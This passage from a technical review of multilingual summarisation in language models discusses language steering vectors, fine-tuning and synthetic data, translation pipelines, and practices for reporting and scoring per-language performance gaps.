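Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, change the model's internal states so that it favours the target language throughout the answer. The method resembles the steering with English summaries that Ryu and colleagues tried, but it adds information about the language rather than about the content.

One method first runs the model on the same sentences in many languages and averages its internal vectors for each language, separately in every layer. Since the sentences mean the same thing, the differences between these averages should mostly reflect the language. Subtracting the average over all languages from each language's average leaves a language vector, r.

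Suppose there are only two languages and the vectors have two numbers. If German averages (3, 1) and French (1, 3), the overall average is (2, 2), so r is (1, −1) for German and (−1, 1) for French. To get a German answer to a French prompt, the method moves each internal vector h towards German and away from French:

h′ = h + α × (r_German − r_French) / |r_German − r_French|

The difference, (2, −2), has a length of 2.83, so with α = 1 the method adds (0.71, −0.71). A larger α pushes the output harder towards German, but changing the vectors too much can make it incoherent. When the prompt and the answer should be in the same language, the method adds only that language's vector.

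The table shows how this version, which needs no training, affects responses to prompts that ask for an answer in a different language. The pass rate is the line-level rate from the Language Confusion Benchmark. Correct answers are measured on MultiQ, a set of general questions, with prompts in seven languages other than English, and count only if they are in the requested language.

| Model | Pass rate, English prompts | With ReCoVeR | Pass rate, other prompts | With ReCoVeR | Correct answers, other prompts (%) | With ReCoVeR |
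|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 93.7 | 16.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 | 95.2 | 58.0 | 88.1 | 27.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 | 94.5 | 35.7 | 76.1 | 17.9 | 27.4 |

Llama's pass rate for answering in the right language almost tripled on the non-English prompts, but its share of correct answers rose by only nine percentage points. About half of its answers in the right language were correct before the vectors were added, and about a quarter afterwards. In Swahili, the pass rate rose from 38.6 to 72.4 per cent while correct answers fell from 22.2 to 13.1 per cent. Llama may have used the right language mainly on easy questions before, or the vectors may damage the content of its answers.

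Sterz and colleagues report that the method leaves Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice test almost unchanged in five languages. The test doesn't measure writing, because the model only has to choose an option. One of their sample answers, in French, is understandable but ungrammatical.

A version of Llama with a small trained component did better, answering 40.6 per cent of the questions correctly after training on 4,400 prompts and answers.

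The method also raised the pass rate by 46 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen when the summary was in a different language from the article. These tests used four CrossSum language pairs, ranging from English and Spanish to Turkish and Swahili. There was little to gain when the prompt and answer were in the same language, as in most XL-Sum tests. Llama and Qwen already passed more than 98 per cent of the time, and the untrained version of the method did not help Gemma.

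ReCoVeR needs access to a model's internal states, so users of a closed commercial model can't apply it. The user must also know the target language in advance.

### Fine-tuning on more languages

None of these methods teaches a model new words or grammar. Fine-tuning on summaries in the target language might, and Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) measured how many summaries it takes in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*. They fine-tuned base versions of Aya 23 (7 and 35 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 English XL-Sum examples plus between 0 and 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They measured ROUGE-L on 250 articles per language, including three languages left out of training (Arabic, Korean and Portuguese).

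Adding other languages to the training data narrowed the 7-billion-parameter model's gap to English by 8.7 per cent, and nearly all of the gain came from the first 400 examples per language. The same model needed about 13 times as many examples to reach its best results in mathematics. The gap narrowed by 14.7 per cent for Llama, which probably saw less text in these languages during pretraining. The 35-billion-parameter model did almost as well after training on English alone as it did with any amount of non-English data.

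The three languages left out of the training improved less consistently and stayed behind the others. Their gap in summarisation was about as large in the 35-billion-parameter model as in the 7-billion one, whereas their gap in mathematics and instruction following almost disappeared in the larger model. Script also mattered, as training on Spanish and French did little for summaries in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but training on Chinese and Japanese improved them.

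A few hundred summaries can teach a model little vocabulary, but they can show it how long a BBC summary is and that the summary should be in the article's language. Some of the gain may therefore come from a higher p and a closer match to the BBC's style, as mT5's jump in Tamil after a single example in *BUFFET* probably did.

Llama's results on general instructions support this. After training on English alone, it averaged 1.44 out of 5 in Arabic and 1.54 in Korean. Any answer in the wrong language automatically got a 1.

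All eight languages in the study have plenty of text on the web, so the figure of 400 examples may not apply to a language such as Khmer, where the model has more to learn. Some languages don't have 400 examples, and nine of the languages in LR-Sum have no training pairs.

### Making more training data

In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos tried to make up for missing summaries with Wikipedia articles. They worked on the seven smallest languages in their LR-Sum selection and created up to 6,000 extra training pairs for each, in three ways:

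- **Extraction.** A program called LexRank picks the two most central sentences of the article as its summary.
- **Self-training.** An mT5 that they had already fine-tuned writes the summary.
- **Back-summarisation.** A model trained to turn summaries into articles writes a new article to fit the sentences that LexRank picked.

The table compares ROUGE-L scores for an mT5 trained on one language's real summaries, the same model with the best of the three kinds of synthetic data added, and an mT5 trained on the real summaries of every language in XL-Sum and LR-Sum.

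| Language | One language | One language, with synthetic data | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorani Kurdish | 29.7 | 44.4 | 39.2 |
| Khmer | 27.5 | 28.5 | 35.1 |
| Armenian | 20.2 | 25.9 | 27.7 |
| Kurmanji Kurdish | 20.2 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Georgian | 18.1 | 22.9 | 25.5 |
| Haitian Creole | 18.7 | 20.9 | 23.2 |
| Macedonian | 19.5 | 20.4 | 21.4 |

Synthetic data helped in every language, but real summaries in other languages helped more, except in Sorani. The best method for Sorani was extraction, which raised ROUGE-2 from 22.0 to 37.7. A score that high suggests that many Sorani reference summaries nearly copy sentences from the article, so a model that learns to copy will match them.

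Khmer gained little from synthetic data because it has few usable Wikipedia articles. Palen-Michel and Lignos discarded any with fewer than five sentences, which left barely more articles than there were real training pairs. Synthetic data is hard to produce for languages with little text, which are also the languages that need it.

Adding synthetic data did not clearly improve the multilingual model. Back-summarisation raised ROUGE-L slightly in a few languages, such as Amharic on XL-Sum (from 29.9 to 30.6), but all three methods lowered it in Lao, from 37.0 to 26.5 or less.

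### Feedback from a judge

Developers can also use feedback to train a model without reference summaries. The model writes several answers, a judge scores them, and training favours the better ones. In principle, a developer can reuse a judge built mainly for English in languages with no summaries. But the judge may be weak in those languages and make the model worse there, as happened with Cohere's translation model.

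Developers can also reward a model for keeping to one language. DeepSeek tried this with its reasoning model R1, but according to Zhang and colleagues it made the model measurably worse at its tasks.

### Larger models and translation through English

Palen-Michel and Lignos also compared the multilingual mT5 with three much larger models, which they prompted without examples to write two-sentence summaries. They then tested two of these models, Aya-Expanse and Gemma 3, in a translate-summarise-translate pipeline, where the model translates the article into English, summarises the translation, and translates the summary back. The table gives ROUGE-L on LR-Sum, and the last row is the average over all 13 languages tested.

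| Language | mT5, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3 70B | Aya-Expanse 32B | Aya-Expanse, pipeline | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 37.94 | 18.08 | 23.88 | 8.10 | 11.63 | 8.80 |
| Lao | 36.98 | 23.52 | 21.36 | 6.41 | 12.46 | 13.25 |
| Khmer | 35.12 | 15.02 | 13.03 | 3.49 | 13.10 | 10.83 |
| Pashto | 35.00 | 25.03 | 24.82 | 14.83 | 21.05 | 17.65 |
| Somali | 28.60 | 23.35 | 23.83 | 13.44 | 19.62 | 15.61 |
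| Georgian | 25.46 | 20.12 | 17.75 | 11.86 | 17.05 | 12.61 |
| Macedonian | 21.39 | 16.35 | 16.07 | 12.00 | 14.94 | 13.15 |
| Average | 29.56 | 20.12 | 19.65 | 10.57 | 16.12 | 13.11 |

The fine-tuned mT5 has the highest score in every language, although it has fewer than a billion parameters. The pipeline lowered Aya-Expanse's average by nearly half and Gemma's by about a fifth. The only score it improved was Gemma's in Lao.

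The pipeline seemed promising because models summarise best in English, but its last step is translation out of English, which models do worst in low-resource languages. A model writing a Khmer summary directly can copy many of the words from the article, whereas in the pipeline's last step it sees only the English summary. A Georgian surname may end up spelled differently than in the article, or a stock phrase may be replaced by a synonym, and ROUGE counts both as misses.

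Gemma's BERTScores fit this explanation. They averaged 84.9 for direct summarisation and 84.6 with the pipeline, so the two sets of summaries may be closer in meaning than their ROUGE scores suggest. However, BERTScore barely penalises even output in the wrong language, so it could also miss a real loss of quality. Aya-Expanse's BERTScore fell from 85.7 to 82.4, and its Khmer ROUGE-L of 3.49 is low enough to suggest that the translation back into Khmer often failed altogether.

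English output looked better in *Beyond English*, possibly because Google Translate translated the summaries back into the target language there, whereas here the LLM had to do it.

### Does the scoring favour the fine-tuned model?

mT5 came first on every metric except the scores of M-Prometheus, the LLM judge, which preferred Aya-Expanse. Every other metric in the comparison measures similarity to the reference summaries. mT5 trained on thousands of summaries from the same two publishers, so it had learned what they include and how they phrase it, while the larger models had seen no examples.

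A good part of a fine-tuned model's lead probably comes from learning the style of the reference summaries. In AfroBench, five worked examples closed about two-thirds of Gemini 1.5 Pro's gap to a fine-tuned model. The examples can't have taught Gemini any of the languages, so most of that gap must have come from not having been shown what the summaries should look like. Copying the references' style doesn't make a summary better. The two open models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned scored higher on ROUGE, but their summaries contained more invented events.

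Length explains less here than it did for ChatGPT in 2023, because the prompt asked for two sentences, about as many as the references have. mT5's lead over the best prompted model is also uneven, at 20 points in Khmer but less than 3 in Amharic, and a general advantage in style should be more even. In Khmer, mT5 may write better than the larger models, though near-copies among the references could produce a similar pattern.

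M-Prometheus scores can't settle the question, since they are unreliable in these languages and may be biased towards the style of large LLMs. Khmer speakers could settle it by rating both sets of summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Palen-Michel and Lignos promise to release all the summaries so that others can run such a study.

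## How should the gap be reported?

In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, the fine-tuned mT5 scores about 9 points higher than the best prompted model on average across 13 languages. But its lead is far larger in Khmer and far smaller in Amharic, which readers can see only because the paper gives a score for every language.

### Current practice

Many papers report one average for all the languages they test, as Adebara and colleagues did for their African languages. Others report an average for each resource group. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025), which reports on the EMMA-500 family of open models, has columns for high, medium-high, medium, medium-low and low-resource languages. On MassiveSumm, a news dataset in 92 languages, one model in the comparison has the same ROUGE-L in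 the high and medium-high columns (5.84), and again in the medium-low and low columns (6.60). The cause could be a copying error or overlapping groups, but readers can't tell which from the averages. The EMMA-500 team also translated the prompts to encourage models to answer in the article's language, but average ROUGE-L and BERTScore don't measure how often this worked.

Ryu and colleagues give much more detail. Their table for gpt-oss-20b lists the languages by resource level, with four grades from an LLM judge, two ROUGE scores and a BERTScore for each. When the model wrote directly in the target language, its ROUGE-1 score was slightly higher in Thai (30.4) than in Chinese (29.5), but its average grade from the judge was lower (4.29 against 4.58). A reader who saw only one of these measures would miss the disagreement.

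Developers report few summarisation results when they release new models. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the release reports of 14 open models that their developers present as multilingual. The table shows how many languages nine of these reports cover on three public benchmarks. A question mark means the survey could not confirm the number.

| Model | Languages supported | Translation (FLORES-200) | Maths (MGSM) | Summaries (XL-Sum) |
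|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 101 | 99 | – | 45 |
| EMMA-500 | 546 | 199 | 10 | 44 |
| FuxiTranyu | 43 | – | – | 15 |
| SEA-LION | 13 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Salamandra | 35 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Aya Expanse | 23 | 22 | 7 | – |
| Babel | 25 | 25 | 10? | – |
| Sailor2 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Qwen2 | about 30 | ? | 10? | – |

Only the first five of the 14 reports include XL-Sum, while 11 include FLORES-200. The reports on Babel and Sailor2, both from 2025, include translation scores but no XL-Sum scores. These counts cover the languages that developers tested, but a developer may test 45 languages and publish only one average.

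The survey also leaves out models whose reports contain no generation results, such as Mixtral. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, the most popular benchmark for multilingual models is MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A model can pass it by returning the letter of the right option, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model can write a Georgian sentence.

The same limit applies to *INCLUDE-2.0*, a much larger test in which Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions in 91 languages to recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They warn that their multiple-choice format doesn't fully measure generation. Per-language scores for commercial models on writing tasks exist, but they often come from outside researchers. Hakimov and colleagues, for example, produced the dialogue-game scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

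### What an average hides

Suppose two models have these ROUGE-L scores:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 17 |
| French | 20 | 17 |
| Hindi | 19 | 16 |
| Swahili | 18 | 15 |
| Georgian | 3 | 15 |
| Average | 16 | 16 |

The two models have equal averages, but model A is better in four languages and scores only 3 in Georgian. Grouping Swahili and Georgian as low-resource gives averages of 10.5 for model A and 15 for model B. The group average shows that A has a problem, but it also makes A look poor in Swahili, where it beats B. A could get its Georgian score by writing bad Georgian every time, or by writing summaries that score 20 in 15 per cent of cases and English ones that score 0 in the rest.

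The method of averaging also affects the score. *ChatGPT Beyond English* used 11,535 English test articles and 500 Kyrgyz ones. ChatGPT's average ROUGE-L is 8.8 if the two languages are weighted equally. It is 13.0 if all 12,035 articles are weighted equally, which is almost the same as the English score because only 4 per cent of the articles are Kyrgyz.

Users who choose a model by its average score may also pick the wrong one for their language. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on questions in their original languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of those differences were statistically significant, so many of the 36 could be due to chance.

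Kreutzer and colleagues found a similar effect when they regrouped published maths and MMLU scores for European languages. Mixtral ranked second of five models across all the languages, but fourth on those with fewer than 10 million speakers.

### Dividing by a baseline

Raw ROUGE scores in two languages are on different scales. One way around this is to divide a model's score by the score of a fine-tuned baseline in the same language, with the same scorer:

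normalised score = model's score / baseline's score

The obvious baseline for ChatGPT's 2023 results on XL-Sum is mT5-XXL. Against this baseline, ChatGPT's normalised score is 0.41 in English, 0.21 in Burmese and 0.14 in Bengali. The table compares these scores with the raw ones, and its "relative to English" columns divide each language's value by the English value.

| Language | Raw score, relative to English | Normalised score | Normalised score, relative to English |
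|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.14 | 0.46 | 1.11 |
| Russian | 0.96 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| Spanish | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Arabic | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| French | 1.06 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| English | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Thai | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Burmese | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Kyrgyz | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Bengali | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

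Normalising moves Russian and Spanish above English, and Hindi below it, but the same three languages stay at the bottom. It also widens the gap for Burmese, because mT5-XXL did better in Burmese than in any other language in the table.

The ratio depends on the baseline as much as on the model. If a prompted model scores 10 in two languages, and the fine-tuned baseline scores 30 in the one with 50,000 training pairs and 20 in the one with 1,000, the normalised scores are 0.33 and 0.50. The model then appears to do better in the language with less data, even though its raw scores are equal. A weak baseline can therefore make a low-resource gap look smaller.

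Dividing by the baseline doesn't remove a scoring bias that adds the same amount to both scores. If a model would score 10 without the bias and its baseline 30, the ratio should be 0.33. A tokeniser that cuts words into small pieces might add five points of accidental matches to each, which would raise the ratio to 15/35, or 0.43.

The ratio also does not separate the effect of empty responses from that of poor answers. If ChatGPT's many empty responses were counted as zero, its normalised score over answered requests alone would be about 0.32 in Bengali and 0.50 in Burmese, which would put Burmese ahead of English (0.42).

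Human ratings can be normalised in the same way, and the method may work better here. In the ratings that Aharoni and colleagues collected, dividing the share of mT5-XXL summaries rated good by the share of BBC summaries rated good cancels some of the difference between strict and lenient raters. The ratio is 1.26 in Bengali, 1.22 in English, 1.14 in Arabic and 1.07 in Turkish, a much narrower range than the raw shares of 16 to 77 per cent. In Japanese it is 1.57, but that comes from about 11 good summaries against 7, so it means very little.

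### Published recommendations

Kreutzer and colleagues take most of their advice from machine translation, where researchers have debated evaluation for decades. They recommend publishing scores for each language and task alongside any average, and considering which languages a model's developers claim to support. They also recommend test prompts originally written in the target language. XL-Sum meets this condition, but many newer benchmarks are translated.

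One study tested the effect of translation by translating prompts in five languages into another language and back, then asking GPT-4o to compare two models' answers. On the original prompts, Aya Expanse 8B's win rate was 18 percentage points higher than Gemma 2 9B's. The difference grew to 32 points when a larger Aya model translated the prompts.

Speakers of the language can catch bad test items before anyone uses them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three Icelandic linguists check samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. The linguists found no valid items in their sample of HellaSwag, a machine-translated test of common sense. In a reading test supposedly translated by people, one list of countries gave Turkey as "kalkúnn", the Icelandic word for the bird. The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted, contained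 no severely flawed items. For technical reasons, the linguists did not check the one Icelandic summarisation dataset on their list.

Per-language scores need confidence intervals, because each is based on fewer examples than the average across languages. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. A handful of prompts was enough to establish Aya's lead in Hebrew, but 300 were too few to tell the models apart in Chinese.

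However, intervals don't protect against a badly chosen setting. The table shows Aya's lead over Qwen in percentage points at three temperatures. A negative number means Qwen won more often.

| Language | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 49.4 | 54.6 | 79.0 |
| Persian | 18.4 | 42.8 | 81.2 |
| Japanese | −10.0 | −3.3 | 42.6 |
| Portuguese | −12.0 | −15.2 | 19.0 |

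Qwen wins in Portuguese at the two lower temperatures and loses at the highest. All of these differences except the one for Japanese at 0.75 are statistically significant, so a paper could report a significant win for either model, depending on the temperature. Kreutzer and colleagues ran their main comparison at a temperature of 1 and noticed only later that this put Qwen at a disadvantage.

They also ask researchers to release prompts, code and model outputs. Published outputs would let anyone rescore an old experiment, which matters when the scorer may have removed every character of an alphabet from the text. In machine translation, the sacreBLEU package prints a short signature with each score, recording its version and settings. ROUGE scores could include a similar signature.

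When an LLM judge replaces speakers' ratings in a multilingual comparison, relying on a single judge is a poor choice because the best judge varies by language. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four judges with people's preferences in 18 languages. GPT-4o and Cohere's Command A each came first in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya Expanse 32B in one. GPT-4o was the best on average, but it reached only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Using a single judge is still the usual practice. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reviews 33 papers, only one of which combined the verdicts of several judges.

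Human raters also disagree or hesitate. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, 27 to 43 per cent of comparisons in 2024 ended in a tie, depending on the language. Asking raters to mark specific errors, as translation researchers now do, gives more information than asking which answer is better.

### Should one score combine quality and language?

BERTScore can stay high when a summary is in the wrong language, so several researchers have built the choice of language into the score. The best-documented attempt is LaSE (Language-agnostic Summary Evaluation), which *CrossSum* introduced for summaries in a different language from the article. It multiplies three numbers:

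LaSE = meaning similarity × language confidence × length penalty

The meaning similarity comes from LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in many languages into comparable vectors. The language confidence is 1 if a language identifier's top guess is the target language. Otherwise it is the probability that the identifier gives to the target language. The length penalty is 1 for a summary up to six units longer than the reference, and falls quickly after that:

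length penalty = exp(1 − g / (r + 6))

Here g is the length of the generated summary and r the length of the reference.

A simpler formula, the Language-Aware Semantic Score (LASS), comes from a blog post, nikodolgow's *Multilingual Isn’t Cross-Lingual* (2025), about short answers to questions in 11 languages. It adds where LaSE multiplies:

LASS = 0.8 × meaning similarity + 0.2 × language match

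The language match is 1 if the answer is in the requested language and 0 if it isn't. The table applies both formulas to three imaginary summaries of a Georgian article, each compared with a reference 20 units long.

| Summary | Meaning similarity | LaSE | LASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but in English (1% confidence that it is Georgian) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Mediocre, in Georgian | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
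| Good, in Georgian, 52 units long | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

LASS ranks the English summary above the mediocre Georgian one, which is hard to defend if the reader knows only Georgian. LaSE scores the English summary close to zero, but it also ranks the long summary well below the mediocre one. Its length penalty would have been severe for ChatGPT in 2023, whose English summaries were nearly five times as long as the BBC's. At 98 units against 20, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.06, so even an otherwise perfect English summary of an English article would have scored close to zero.

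The main argument for merging language correctness and quality into one score is that a summary in the wrong language is useless to many readers, and a separate quality score can hide this. *ConVerSum* (2024) gives an example of a summary mixing English and Bengali that still gets a high BERTScore, while its LaSE drops. A single score also makes it easier to rank models or choose between versions during training, and a developer can't raise it with a model that writes fluent English instead of the target language.

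The case against a single combined score is stronger for anyone who wants to explain the gap. A LASS of 0.694, the average for the largest models in nikodolgow's test, could come from a model that always uses the right language with a similarity of 0.62, or from one that never does with a similarity of 0.87. One extra sentence in the prompt might fix the second model, while the first needs better training.

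Both formulas also rely on tools that may be weak in low-resource languages. *CrossSum* suggests that LaBSE may give matching sentences lower similarity scores when their languages are distant or have little parallel text. In a merged score, this would appear as lower summary quality.

A compromise is to penalise only the part of the score that depends on the language. *Left Behind* (2026), which tests eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, gives an answer in the wrong language a fluency score of zero, whatever its content. This rule needs a reliable way to tell Kazakh from Kyrgyz, since a good Kazakh answer mistaken for Kyrgyz would lose all its fluency points.

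It is better to publish the correct-language rate and the conditional score separately, because readers can multiply them to get a single number but can't recover them from the product. Ukarapol and colleagues report ROUGE and wrong-language output in separate tables, and count wrong-language output by token, line and whole response. This separation also lets readers spot the inconsistency in their Japanese results, which a combined score would have hidden.

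The conditional score can mislead when two models answer in the target language at different rates. If one model writes Georgian for 25 of 100 articles and another for all 100, the fairest comparison uses the 25 that both summarised in Georgian. Otherwise the first model may score well because it wrote Georgian only for the easy articles.

### What to state for each language

A paper or model report that gives the following for every language lets readers judge most of the gaps it claims:

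- The correct-language rate, with the name of the language identifier and the rule for summaries that mix languages.
- The conditional score, next to the ordinary score over all outputs. Empty responses need a count of their own.
- The scorer's name and version, its tokeniser and stemmer, the variant of ROUGE-L, and any clean-up of the outputs before scoring.
- The full prompt and the language it is in, including any worked examples, and whether it names the output language. The temperature belongs here too.
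- The number of test articles, with a confidence interval for each score. With 500 articles and a correct-language rate of 25 per cent, the rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and the conditional score rests on only 125 summaries.
- The limit on output length, since the same number of tokens allows fewer words in some languages than in others, and the average length of the summaries.
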